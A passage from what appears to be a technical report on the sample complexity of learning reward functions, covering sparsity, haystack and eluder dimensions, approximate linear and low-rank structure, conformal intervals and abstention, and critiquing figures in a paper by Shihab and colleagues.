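Under sparsity, the learner knows that only s cells are non-zero, but not which ones. Even the strictest version, s = 1, leaves the whole spike family possible, and the learner in the lower-bound proofs already knows that all rewards but one are zero.

A larger s makes it easier to find one reward but hardly easier to find them all. If 10 randomly placed cells out of 10,000 are non-zero, a learner with exact labels needs about 909 labels on average to find the first and about 9,092 to find all ten.

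Sparsity does save something when rewards are random, and Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, established how much. In their setting a state arrives at random in each round, the learner picks one of A actions, and it sees that action's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner must find a policy within ε of the best in a given class Π. They call the rewards s-sparse if, in each state, the rewards of all actions add up to at most s. (A thousand actions worth 0.001 each are therefore 1-sparse, though none of them is zero.) Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

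(s/ε² + A/ε) × log|Π|

rounds, compared with (A/ε²) × log|Π| without sparsity. They also proved a lower bound of order A/ε + s/ε², so both terms are necessary. For 1,000 actions and s = 1, leaving out the logarithms:

| ε | Without sparsity, A/ε² | With sparsity, s/ε² + A/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 110,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 2 million |

Sparsity doesn't reduce the A/ε term, which comes from searching for the rewarded action. The proof of this term uses a spike. One of two states occurs with probability ε, and in that state a single action has reward 1. All other rewards are zero. A policy that misses the rewarded action loses ε in expected reward. To find it, the learner has to try about half of the actions in the rare state, which comes up once in 1/ε rounds on average. The search therefore takes about A/(2ε) rounds, or 50,000 for A = 1,000 and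 ε = 0.01.

Sparsity reduces the number of labels needed to measure rewards precisely. In one of their two methods, Erez and colleagues choose actions uniformly at random for at least half of the exploration. For the rest, they favor actions that seem to have high rewards, in proportion to the expected square of their reward. Because the rewards in a state add up to at most s, only a few actions can need many labels.

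This saving depends on the kind of noise. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action with mean reward zero gives exactly zero every time, so one positive reward proves that an action's mean is positive. An action that gives reward 1 with probability ε is therefore detected after about 1/ε tries. If every label instead carries an error with variance 1, an action with mean zero can also produce positive labels. Detecting an action with mean ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, so the noisy spike bound still holds.

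The search term also still depends on the size of the state space, through log|Π|. If any policy on S states is allowed, log|Π| equals S log A, and the search term becomes SA/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

Much of the optimism about sparse problems comes from compressed sensing, which recovers N numbers, of which only s are non-zero, from on the order of s log(N/s) measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of many entries. For a spike, two exact sums are enough. The unweighted sum gives the height D, and weighting each cell by its index gives D times the spike's position, so dividing the second sum by the first gives the position. A label, by contrast, measures only one cell. A score for a whole episode is closer to a weighted sum, but it covers only the cells the agent visited.

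Majumdar adapts a compressed-sensing algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, to find the k useful actions among M. The algorithm repeatedly selects the action whose data best explain the part of the rewards that is still unexplained. But each of his data points involves only one action, so in effect the algorithm evaluates each action from its own data alone. With d numbers describing the state, his rate of kd log M samples is enough only if nearly all the samples are of useful actions. If the useful actions are unknown and the learner tries all M equally, it needs about d log M samples of each, or Md log M in total.

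### Is there one number that measures difficulty?

Known features, smoothness and sparsity each required a separate calculation. In classification theory, a single number, the VC dimension, determines which classes of yes-or-no rules a program can learn from random examples. A similar number for reward classes would be convenient.

One candidate is the haystack dimension, which *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2010) defines for finite classes and exact labels. When the learner labels a cell x, it can cross off every reward function that disagrees with the label. It can also cross off every function that has its maximum at x, because it has now tried a best cell for that function. For a set G of functions, let ρ(G) be the largest share of G that the learner is certain to cross off by labelling one cell, whatever the label turns out to be. The haystack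 dimension of a class is 1/ρ(G) for the subset G with the smallest ρ(G).

In the spike family, a zero at x rules out only the spike at x, one of the N functions. The haystack dimension is therefore N, the largest value possible for N functions. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs a number of labels at least on the order of the haystack dimension to find a maximum. A greedy algorithm that always picks the cell with the largest guaranteed share needs at most the haystack dimension times log|F| labels, where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

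They also construct a class that looks like the spike family but is easy to learn. It has n signpost cells, each worth 0 or 1, and 2ⁿ prize cells, one of which is worth 2 and the rest 0. The signpost values give the prize's position in binary. With n = 20 there are over a million prize cells, but the labels of the 20 signposts are enough to locate the prize. The haystack dimension is correspondingly small, between n and 2n. An algorithm designed for smooth rewards would take exponentially long because it doesn't use the signposts.

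The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is more widely used in reinforcement learning. For exact labels, it is the length of the longest sequence of cells in which, for each cell, some two functions in the class agree on all earlier cells but disagree on that one. (The general version allows for small disagreements.) It is d for rewards linear in d features and N − 1 for spikes. As long as at least two cells remain, a spike in the next cell and a spike in a later one agree on all earlier cells but disagree on the next. Only the last cell's reward can be deduced from the others.

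A small eluder dimension guarantees that few labels are enough. Let the learner always take the function with the highest maximum among those that fit its labels so far, and label the cell where that maximum lies. If the label is as high as predicted, the cell is optimal. If it isn't, the cell was open, and that can't happen more often than the eluder dimension allows. The converse is false, as the signposts show:

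| Class | Haystack dimension | Eluder dimension | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in N cells | N | N − 1 | about N |
| 20 signposts and 2²⁰ prize cells | 20 to 40 | at least 1,048,575 | 20 |
| One known cell always scores 1, the others 0 or 1 | 1 | N − 1 | 0 |

For spikes the two dimensions are equally good, but in the other two rows the haystack dimension is far closer to the number of labels needed. Its upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log|F|. Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting*, relate the haystack dimension to the number of labels a well-informed teacher would have to reveal to settle which cell is best, and the same factor separates those two quantities. Linear rewards with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so bounds that depend on log|F| don't help. Amin and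 colleagues extend their analysis to infinite classes, but according to *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), those results are generally not tight.

### Why no general dimension exists

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no dimension with finite character can work for every reward class. A dimension has finite character if one can show that it is at least d using only a finite set of cells and the finite list of reward patterns that the class produces on them. The usual dimensions, such as the VC dimension and the eluder dimension, have this property.

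The proof starts with any class whose dimension is at least d, and d cells that show this. It then changes every function in the class so that its reward at one other cell, x₀, encodes the position of its best cell. The patterns on the original d cells stay the same, so the dimension is still at least d. But the learner needs only two labels, one at x₀ and one at the cell encoded there, and it keeps whichever cell has the higher reward. Since this works for every d, a large dimension can't imply that a class is hard.

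This construction doesn't rule out the haystack dimension, because that dimension doesn't have finite character. It depends on where each function has its maximum over the whole table, which can't be determined from a few cells, and it drops to at most 2 once x₀ carries the code.

The theorem assumes exact labels and at least as many possible reward values as cells. For the desk robot, the reward at x₀ would have to distinguish 3,145,728 positions, which takes 22 binary digits. A supervisor's score is far less precise. Noise also makes the code harder to read. If N codes are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and labels have variance 1, telling neighbouring codes apart takes on the order of N² labels, or 100 million for N = 10,000. Brukhim and colleagues give classes that need only one label when labels are exact, but that no number of labels can solve when labels have variance 1.

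So the theorem rules out a universal formula, but it is weak evidence that realistic reward classes can't be analyzed. For rewards that take only two values, *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* characterizes the optimal number of exact labels using a quantity related to the teaching dimension, the number of examples a teacher needs to identify a function. It also constructs infinite classes for which the standard axioms of set theory don't determine whether learning is possible.

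A class that needs few labels can still be computationally hard to learn. Brukhim and colleagues construct one in which two labels always suffice, but no algorithm can choose them in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

### Characterizations that do exist

With enough noise, a simple quantity determines whether a class is learnable, meaning that the average regret per round goes to zero. Suppose the learner must pick a cell blindly, from a probability distribution of its choice. Let γ be the largest probability of landing within α of the best reward that it can guarantee for every function in the class. For spikes in N cells, the uniform distribution is best and gives γ = 1/N. In earlier work on a fixed reward function with arbitrary bounded noise, Hanneke and Wang showed that a class is learnable exactly when γ is positive for every α > 0.

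*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) extends this to an adversary that may switch to another function in the class every round. The condition is the same, except that γ must also be positive for all averages of functions in the class. Suppose the cells are the points between 0 and 1, and each function gives a reward of 1 on exactly half of them and 0 on the rest. A random cell is then optimal half the time, so γ = ½ and a fixed function is easy to learn. But two such functions can both give 1 at a single point, while at every other point only one of them does. Their average is 1 at that point and ½ everywhere else. An adversary can choose such a pair in secret and pick one of the two at random every round. The learner then cannot find the one best cell among infinitely many.

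For a finite table of N cells, γ is at least 1/N, so every class is learnable. The number of labels needed ranges from about log(1/γ) to about 1/γ, apart from factors that depend on the accuracy. The signposts are near the low end of this range and the spikes near the high end. In a noisy version of the signpost example, each signpost has a reward of 0 or ½, the prize has a reward of 1, and each label is 1 with probability equal to the cell's reward and 0 otherwise. With 20 signposts, γ is 2⁻²⁰, but nine labels on each signpost, 180 in all, are enough to locate the prize with probability at least 96%. A spike among 2²⁰ cells has the same γ but takes hundreds of thousands of labels to find.

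In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) obtain the actual rate for a narrower problem. Each state has exactly one right action, states arrive at random, and the learner finds out only whether the action it chose was right. Their measure, the bandit DS dimension, is defined using a set of states and a finite collection of answer keys for those states. For every key and every state i in the set, the collection must contain at least Nᵢ other keys that differ from it only at state i. The dimension B is the largest possible sum of the Nᵢ. Reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of B/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

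Hanneke and colleagues attribute this positive result to the sparsity of the rewards, since only one action per state earns a reward. The coded cell also can't occur in their setting, because a right-or-wrong answer carries at most one bit and the learner can't go to a particular state to read it.

If nothing connects the states, any action may be right in any of them, so Nᵢ = A − 1 and B = S(A − 1). For 1,000 states and 10 actions, B is 9,000, nearly as many as the 10,000 cells in the full table. If the learner knows in advance that only two particular actions could be right in each state, B falls to 1,000, which is still one unknown answer per state.

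## When the assumed structure holds only approximately

Sixty-three labels determine the desk robot's whole reward table if its rewards are exactly linear in the 20 variables. Real rewards seldom fit a model exactly. The misspecification e is the largest difference in any cell between the true reward and the nearest function that satisfies the assumption. Suppose throwing paper away scores 1 at an empty desk and −1 at an occupied one, and throwing anything else away scores −1. A linear function has one weight for paper and one for occupied desks, and whatever the weights, it misses at least one of these scores by 0.5 or more.

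Some loss is unavoidable, because a table with e in one cell and −e in all the others lies within e of the table of zeros, which nearly every structural assumption allows. All N spikes of height 2e are therefore possible again, and a learner must search about half the cells on average to come closer than 2e to the best reward. This loss is harmless when e is small, but a small error can also hide spikes many times larger than the error itself.

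### Nearly orthogonal features

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially many can be almost perpendicular. Du and colleagues use this fact to prove their lower bounds. Each of the N cells gets a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two of these vectors lies between −e and e. If the weights θ equal cell i's feature vector, the predicted reward is exactly 1 in cell i and within e of zero everywhere else, which approximates a spike of height 1 in cell i. The same features work for every i, so every spike in the family is within e of a linear reward, and the learner still has N cells to search.

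Such vectors exist whenever

d ≥ 8 ln N / e².

One can find such vectors by setting each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d with an independent fair coin toss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the inner product of two of these vectors falls outside the allowed range with probability at most 2 exp(−de²/2), which is 2/N⁴ at this value of d. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the construction fails with probability below 1/N².

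For the robot's 3,145,728 cells and e = 0.1, the formula gives 11,970 features. If the reward were exactly linear in these features, 11,970 well-chosen labels would determine the whole table, and collecting them would take 33 hours at ten seconds per label. If the reward is linear only to within 0.1, finding a spike of height 1 with certainty takes about 1.57 million labels on average, or 182 days at the same rate. With 40 yes-or-no variables instead of 20, the table has 3.3 trillion cells, but 23,060 features are enough to approximate every spike to within 0.1.

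Features made by tossing coins contain no information about where the reward is. They fit every spike only because there are so many of them. Since random vectors nearly always work, Du and colleagues conclude that almost all feature maps are hard in this sense. Their own theorem puts the spike at a leaf of a binary tree with H levels, and the features predict the long-run value of every policy to within e. An agent that knows all the transitions still needs on the order of

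min( S, 2ᴴ, exp(de²/16) )

episodes to come within ½ of the best return with probability 0.9.

### Why the positive results do not contradict this

Older guarantees, based on the eluder dimension, seemed to point the other way. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, compared the two. Their learner keeps every weight vector that fits the labels so far with a root-mean-square error of at most e. It then labels the cell where the remaining vectors disagree most. A large disagreement means that the label will rule out many of them, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The learner finds a cell within ε of the best in at most

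3d ln(1 + 1/(de²))

trials, provided that

ε ≥ 2e (1 + √(3d ln(1 + 1/(de²)))).

The weights must have length at most 1. The proof also requires this of the feature vectors, though the theorem omits that condition. The guarantee does not depend on the number of cells in the table. With 100 features and e = 0.001, about 2,760 trials are enough to come within 0.11 of the best reward. With e = 0.01, the guarantee is only that the result comes within 0.76 of the best reward, which is of little use for rewards between 0 and 1.

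Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz prove a similar result with better constants in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. They choose the cells with a near-optimal experimental design, label each one once and fit the weights by least squares. Each label may be off by e from the linear part of the reward. The design keeps these errors from adding up to more than e√(2d) in any cell, and the cell's own deviation from linearity adds at most e. A learner that picks the cell with the highest prediction may overestimate that cell and underestimate the best one, so its loss is at most

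2e(1 + √(2d)).

This takes at most 4d ln ln d + 16 exact labels.

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different levels of accuracy. With 11,970 features and e = 0.1, Lattimore and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 31. Every cell satisfies this when the best reward is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The lower bound applies to finding the spike, which requires a loss below 1.

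To see where the change happens, let the spike have height ε instead of 1. The features then need to match it only to a relative accuracy of e/ε, and the lower bound becomes

½ exp( (d − 1)e²/(8ε²) )

labels, for a large enough table. With 10,000 features, the two formulas give:

| Largest acceptable loss | Exact labels |
|---|---|
| 5e | at least 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 8e | at least 150 million |
| 10e | at least 134,000 |
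| 285e | at most 89,000 |

The exponent shrinks to about 1/8 when ε reaches e√d, so from there on the lower bound is too small to constrain the learner. A learner that needs the number of labels not to depend on N must therefore accept a loss of order e√d. Van Roy and Dong conclude that, in practice, e and d have to be judged together. If a few features fit the reward closely, they must be informative, but thousands of features may fit it well without being informative.

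For the desk robot, which has 21 features for each action, at most 109 labels per action bring every predicted score to within 7.5e of its true value. Choosing the action with the highest prediction then loses at most 15e in any state. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the linear model must be right to within 0.0067 in all three million cells. The rule about paper and occupied desks makes e at least 0.5, so the bound on the loss is at least 7.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

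The choice of cells also affects the error. With the simplest 63 labels, from states with at most one variable set to "yes", the prediction for the state where every variable is "yes" can be wrong by 40e.

Noise doesn't change the picture much. For a bandit with N arms and T rounds, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

√(dT ln(NT)) + eT√d ln T.

The first term divided by T goes to zero as T grows, but the second doesn't, so more labels can't remove the loss from a wrong model. In a discounted MDP whose features approximate the long-run value of every policy, the loss is of order e√d/(1 − γ)², where the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9.

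These difficulties come from searching for the maximum. They don't arise in ordinary supervised learning, where the learner is judged by its average error on data like those it trained on. With n labels, the average squared error is of order d/n + e², without the factor d on e². Predicting zero everywhere is an excellent model of a spike by that measure, since it is right in all but one cell.

### Low rank with unknown factors

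Known features at least protect the learner when e = 0. Low rank doesn't do even that, because every spike has rank one exactly.

Incoherence rules out exact spikes, but a small approximation error can undo its benefits too. Du and colleagues' construction relies on an older result that the n × n identity matrix, which has full rank, is within e, in every entry, of a matrix whose rank is only of order (log n)/e². Suppose a reward table has 100,000 states and 100,000 actions, and each state has one right action, chosen at random, that scores 1 while all others score 0. With e = 0.25, 1,474 dimensions are enough to give the actions nearly orthogonal vectors, and each state can be given the vector of its right action. The inner products then form a table of rank at most 1,474 that is within 0.25 of every true reward. Its factors are made of random signs, so they are well spread out and the table's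 coherence is close to the minimum. Yet the learner still needs about 50,000 labels in each state to find the right action, because the right action in one state doesn't depend on the right action in any other.

Shihab and colleagues note that one can add a slack term to their regret bound for rewards that are not exactly low-rank plus sparse, but they don't give its size. In this example, an error of 0.25 can make a learner lose the whole reward of 1, and in larger tables a smaller error can do the same.

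### Low-rank dynamics and a given class of policies

An agent could avoid modelling rewards and assume only that some simple policy is good, but it may still need exponentially many trials. In the binary tree, a linear policy can represent the best path exactly using one feature, which is +1 for left and −1 for right, and a separate weight at each level. Policies of this form can reach every leaf, however, so the agent still has to try on the order of 2ᴴ of them. Du and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound even when the best policy is exactly linear and separates good actions from bad ones by a clear margin.

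*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) studies whether low-rank transitions help with agnostic learning. An agnostic learner receives a class Π of policies and must come within ε of the best one in it, however poor that policy is. The paper assumes that under each policy in Π, the matrix of transition probabilities between states has rank at most d. The expected reward at each step is then a fixed linear combination of the expected rewards at the previous d steps, so a learner can estimate these rewards for the first 3d steps and extrapolate to the rest of the episode.

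The algorithm acts at random and evaluates each policy on the episodes whose first 3d actions match the policy's choices. With two actions, one episode in 4,096 matches a given policy when d = 4, and about one in a billion when d = 10. The number of episodes the algorithm needs is polynomial in the horizon H and in log|Π| but exponential in d.

No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. For two actions and sufficiently long episodes, the lower bound is of order

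(H/(41d))^(d/2) / (Hε²)

episodes. If episodes are a million times as long as the rank, this comes to about 150/ε² for d = 4 and 9 × 10¹⁴/ε² for d = 10, leaving out constants. The hard problem is a kind of combination lock, where an agent that follows the best policy gets a reward with probability ½ + ε at each step, and one that has made a mistake gets it with probability ½.

The bound holds even if Π contains the optimal policy, so the difficulty isn't that the class is wrong. The learner has no features and no class of value functions to fit, and low rank alone doesn't replace them. Positive results for low-rank dynamics usually assume one or the other. (The result limits the rank of the transitions, and not of the reward table.)

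Later work looked for properties of the policy class Π that would make the agnostic goal feasible. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) proposes the spanning capacity C, the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at one step of any deterministic MDP. With a simulator that can start in any state, on the order of HC log(|Π|/δ)/ε² samples are enough (the form of the bound given in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and some dependence on C is unavoidable. If the agent instead has to move from state to state, a small C is not enough.

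### Abstention and "graceful degradation"

Shihab and colleagues propose abstention as the remedy for a wrong model. Where a cell's confidence interval is wide, PAMC gives the agent an exploration bonus instead of the predicted reward. They claim in Proposition 1 that the method therefore "degrades gracefully rather than catastrophically", but they give no proof. The proposition's notation also conflicts with the algorithm's. A low value of C(s,a) makes the agent abstain in the proposition but use the prediction in the algorithm.

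PAMC builds the intervals from residuals, which are the differences between the labels and the fitted values. Suppose an agent has labelled 5,000 of 10,000 cells and every label was zero. The fitted table is zero everywhere, so all the residuals are zero and all the intervals are narrow. If the spike is in one of the other 5,000 cells, the agent confidently estimates that cell's reward as zero, even though it is the only cell that matters.

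A better formula for the intervals can't solve this. The blank table and the 5,000 tables with a spike in an unlabelled cell all produce the same labels, and so the same intervals. A narrow interval around zero in any unlabelled cell is wrong for one of those tables. Intervals that are right for all of the tables must be wide in every unlabelled cell, so the agent has to search all of those cells.

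Residuals could reveal a model that is wrong in many places, but PAMC's sparse part can fit whatever the low-rank part misses. In the extreme case, the low-rank part is zero and the sparse part copies the labels, so the residuals stay small whatever the rank of the true table.

Labels that the fit hasn't used are more informative. If the model is badly wrong in 1% of the cells, a random sample of 299 such labels has a 95% chance of including at least one of those cells. If it is badly wrong in only one cell out of 10,000, the chance falls to 3%.

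Shihab and colleagues report that their intervals contained the true reward about 95% of the time. With a single spike among 10,000 cells, a narrow interval around zero contains the true reward in every cell but the spike, or 99.99% of them. In their stress tests, the agent abstained more as the rank of the reward rose. This is encouraging for errors spread over the table, though the paper shows the results only as curves.

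### What conformal prediction guarantees

To make the intervals more reliable, the paper suggests conformal prediction, which turns any model's predictions into intervals without assuming that the model is right. The simplest version sets aside some labels for calibration, fits the model to the rest, and measures the model's absolute error on each calibration label. With 99 calibration labels and a target of 95%, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. If the new cell and the calibration cells are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new cell's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The interval therefore contains the new cell's label at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this percentage "coverage", but this report calls it the "hit rate" to avoid confusion with coverage of cells by data.

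An agent's policy favours some cells, so its labels are not exchangeable with the missing rewards. *Conformalized matrix completion* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2023) corrects for this when cells are seen independently, each with its own probability p. It weights each calibration error by (1 − p)/p, the odds that the cell is missing, so a calibration cell with p = 0.1 counts 81 times as much as one with p = 0.9. If the probabilities are known, the share of unseen cells whose intervals contain the true reward is, on average, at least the target, for any table and any completion method. Estimating the probabilities lowers this guarantee by an amount that depends on the errors in the weights.

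In simulations with 500 × 500 tables of rank 8, the method kept the hit rate near the 90% target when the fitted rank was anywhere from 2 to 40, and also when the factors violated incoherence. Conventional intervals often fell well short of the target when the fitted rank was too high. On daily sales from 1,115 shops, the conventional hit rate dropped to 75% in one test, while the conformal hit rate stayed around 90%.

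These tests are easier for the method than an agent's data would be. In the sales test with uneven gaps, every cell had a 38% to 62% chance of being seen, whereas a policy can easily choose one action 90 times as often as another. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that conformal methods for matrices assume that entries go missing independently. An agent's visits depend on each other, since one state leads to the next.

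The bounds for estimated probabilities are also weak for typical reward tables. Under a simple logistic model of the gaps, the guaranteed hit rate falls by order √(ln(max(S,A))/min(S,A)). With 1,000 states and 10 actions, this is 0.83 ignoring constants, which would reduce a 90% target to a guarantee of about 7%.

Rarely seen cells can make the intervals infinitely wide. Suppose 1,000 calibration labels all come from cells with p = 0.9, and one unseen cell has p = 0.01. Gui and colleagues set a single threshold for all unseen cells, using the largest weight among them. That one cell accounts for 47% of the total weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. For a 90% target, every interval in the table is infinite unless there are at least 8,019 such calibration labels. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) suggests that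 this worst-case weighting is probably too cautious when more structure is available. A learner without that structure can at least treat an infinite interval as a valid reason to abstain.

Even if the 90% intervals contain the true reward exactly 90% of the time, that rate is an average over cells. If 9,000 cells are unseen, the intervals may miss the true reward in 900 of them, and those may be the cells with large rewards. The agent also picks cells with high predictions rather than random ones, so it tends to pick cells where the model overestimates the reward.

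In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They review a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee the hit rate at each individual point only if its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point that has zero probability of its own. They then consider a weaker goal, a hit rate of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the overall hit rate to 1 − αδ achieves this, and they prove that no method does essentially better.

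A cell in a finite table has nonzero probability, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it directly. The simple remedy is to raise the overall hit rate enough to guarantee the desired rate in every cell, but this takes too many labels. Guaranteeing 90% in each of 10,000 equally likely cells would require an overall hit rate of 99.999%. Split conformal prediction needs 99,999 calibration labels before it can give a finite interval at that level, whereas labeling every cell once would take 10,000.

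### What abstention does secure

If the intervals are wide wherever the agent lacks good evidence, abstention stops it from acting on unsupported reward predictions. The agent then explores as it would without the structural assumption, which takes on the order of N/p steps with exact labels, and having tried a model first does not reduce that number.

Whether this fallback is safe depends on what the agent does in the uncertain cells. During training, PAMC's exploration bonus draws the agent to them, so abstention makes a visit more likely even when a cell holds a disastrous reward instead of a prize. Shihab and colleagues also suggest restricting the deployed policy to actions with narrow intervals, or switching to a conservative baseline. That avoids unknown disasters if the intervals are trustworthy, but it also prevents the agent from collecting any prize in a cell whose reward it has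 never observed.

An agent that can visit cells in any order can secure the fallback without confidence intervals. It alternates between steps of a plain sweep through the table and steps its model recommends. The agent may find a good cell early if the model is right, and the search takes about twice as long as the sweep alone if the model is wrong. With 10,000 cells, exact labels and p = 0.01, a wrong model raises the number of steps needed to find a spike with probability 2/3 from 667,000 to roughly 1.3 million.

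## What could justify a structural assumption

An agent that divides its steps between a plain sweep and a model's suggestions saves labels only if the model is right, though it loses little otherwise. Someone has to judge whether the model is right before the missing rewards come in, and a good fit to the labels already collected is not enough. They can rely on knowledge of how the reward was made, a test on randomly chosen cells, or the assumption's success on similar problems.

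### What the labels alone can settle

Labels can show that a reward table does not have low rank. Every 2 × 2 block of a rank-one table has determinant zero. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for throwing a wrapper away, −1 for setting it aside, and 0.5 for doing either with a sheet of paper. The determinant of these four scores is 1 × 0.5 − (−1) × 0.5 = 1, so the desk robot's table can't have rank one. In general, a fully labelled block of r + 1 states and r + 1 actions with a non-zero determinant rules out rank r. If the labels are noisy, the determinant has to be further from zero than the noise can explain.

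A small number of labels can't even do that. If no state has more than r labels, some table of rank r or less fits them exactly, whatever their values. We can build one by giving each action a random vector of r numbers, so that any r of these vectors are linearly independent, and then solving for each state's r numbers. On its first morning, the robot received one label each for the wrapper, the phone and the mug. Rank-one tables with column factors (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both fit these labels, but throwing the phone away scores −1 in the first table and 1 in the second.

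No set of labels can show that a low-rank assumption holds for the unlabelled cells, because adding a spike to one of those cells changes none of the labels and raises the rank by at most one.

### Knowing how the reward was made

The strongest reason to assume a structure is knowledge of the process that produces the rewards. Partial knowledge is the useful case, since a designer with complete knowledge could compute the table without any labels. If the supervisor scores four criteria and adds up the points with fixed but undisclosed weights, the reward is linear in those criteria, and the designer can work out the weights from four well-chosen exact labels. The assumption fails when the supervisor departs from the scoring sheet, for example because a sweet wrapper has a phone number written on it.

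Robot designers usually know less than this. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, which may come from an engineer, from training, or from a language model that has read a description of the task. Even when the list of features is right, human teaching can leave some of the weights undetermined. If every desk was empty during training, for example, any weight for "somebody is sitting here" fits the labels equally well. The robot looks for such features using statistical patterns in the teaching data, then asks questions about them. The answers can supply a missing weight, but the method takes the list of candidate features as given, so it can't find one that was left out.

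### Tests on random cells

If nobody knows how the reward was made, an experimenter can label randomly drawn cells and compare the labels with the model's predictions. A sample of 299 labels has a 95% chance of exposing a model that is badly wrong in 1% of the cells, but the draw has to be random over the cells that matter. The first version of Shihab and colleagues' paper sets aside 20% of the observed rewards for calibration, but the agent's policy determined which cells those rewards came from, so they test the model only where the agent already goes.

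Trying many models on the same labels also weakens the test. An experimenter who tries 20 models and keeps whichever passes needs 597 labels for the same protection, because each bad model has its own chance of passing by luck.

Testing a policy can take far fewer labels than testing a whole reward table. The loss from a learned reward comes from over-estimation along the learned policy and under-estimation along the best one. To check for over-estimation, the agent runs its policy and gets labels at random moments. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality 738 labels are enough to estimate the average reward per step to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states and actions. If the policy earns less than the model predicted, the model is wrong.

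There is no matching test for under-estimation, because nobody knows which cells the best policy visits. An agent that has missed a spike predicts a return of zero, earns zero, and passes the test for over-estimation. So with a few hundred labels, a designer can find out whether a policy is as good as predicted, but not whether a far better one exists. The first may matter more to someone mainly worried about disasters.

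### Effective rank and the 2025 survey

Another kind of evidence is the spectrum of a table, meaning its list of singular values. Real tables seldom have exactly low rank, since a little noise makes every singular value positive. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which gives little weight to the small ones. One version is

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6. Another definition of effective rank counts the components needed to capture 90% of the sum of squares. Neither measure can exceed the exact rank, which is at most A for an S × A table with fewer actions than states.

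The first version of Shihab and colleagues' paper reports an effective rank of 47.2 for random gridworlds, which appears to exceed this limit. An agent in a gridworld usually has four moves, or five if it can stay put, so its reward table can't have an effective rank above five. The figure can't be the rank of the paper's feature model either, because that model uses 32 numbers per state and per action, which limits its rank to 32.

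They must have measured some other matrix, perhaps a map of the grid with a row for each vertical position and a column for each horizontal one. By the formula above, a square map of independent random rewards has an effective rank of about 0.72 times its side, so a 65 × 65 map would come out at about 47. But low rank in such a map would only mean that rewards follow a simple spatial pattern. It would not show that the rewards for one action predict those for another, which completing a state-action table requires.

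The same version surveys 100 applications and reports exploitable structure in 52% of them. It is hard to give much weight to any of the paper's figures for how common such structure is, though a reliable one would be a useful base rate for anyone with a new problem. The survey's cut-off was an effective rank of 50, which the random gridworlds would pass. The shares for individual sectors average 54%, which is possible if the sectors differ in size. The paper's conclusion gives a different figure, 78% of 25 domains, but that would be 19.5 domains. The second version contains no survey.

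An appendix gives two tests of whether the method suits a problem. The first requires that fewer than 20 components capture 90% of the variance, and the second requires an effective rank below a tenth of the number of states or actions, whichever is smaller. Any reward table with fewer than 20 actions passes the first test, including every Atari reward table, since Atari games have at most 18 actions. A table with ten or fewer actions also always fails the second test, because an effective rank is never below 1.

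Measuring the spectrum is also difficult when most rewards are missing. The appendix recommends a singular value decomposition of the available reward samples, but the decomposition needs a number in every cell. Suppose every reward in a 1,000 × 1,000 table is 1, a random half of the cells have no label, and the software fills those cells with zeros. The true table has rank one, but the filled-in table needs about 390 components to capture 90% of the variance. The extra components come from the pattern of missing labels.

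### Why low-rank values are not evidence about rewards

Much of the interest in low rank within reinforcement learning concerns value tables, whose entries combine a reward with the discounted return that follows. A value table can have low rank when the reward table doesn't. Suppose all actions are equally good in every state, so that the value of each is v(s). The value table then has rank one. The rewards, however, are

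R(s,a) = v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state),

and the second term can differ from action to action in any pattern, so the reward table can have rank A. The reverse also happens. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in a goal state, whatever it does there, the reward table has rank one. The value table then has to encode how far each action leaves the agent from the goal, and its rank can be as high as A.

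The successor measure provides a warning about assuming low rank without checking. For a given policy, it is the S × S table of how often the agent, starting from one state, can expect to visit each other state, with later visits discounted. Several methods for reaching arbitrary goals assume that this table has approximately low rank. If P is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, the successor measure is

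I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

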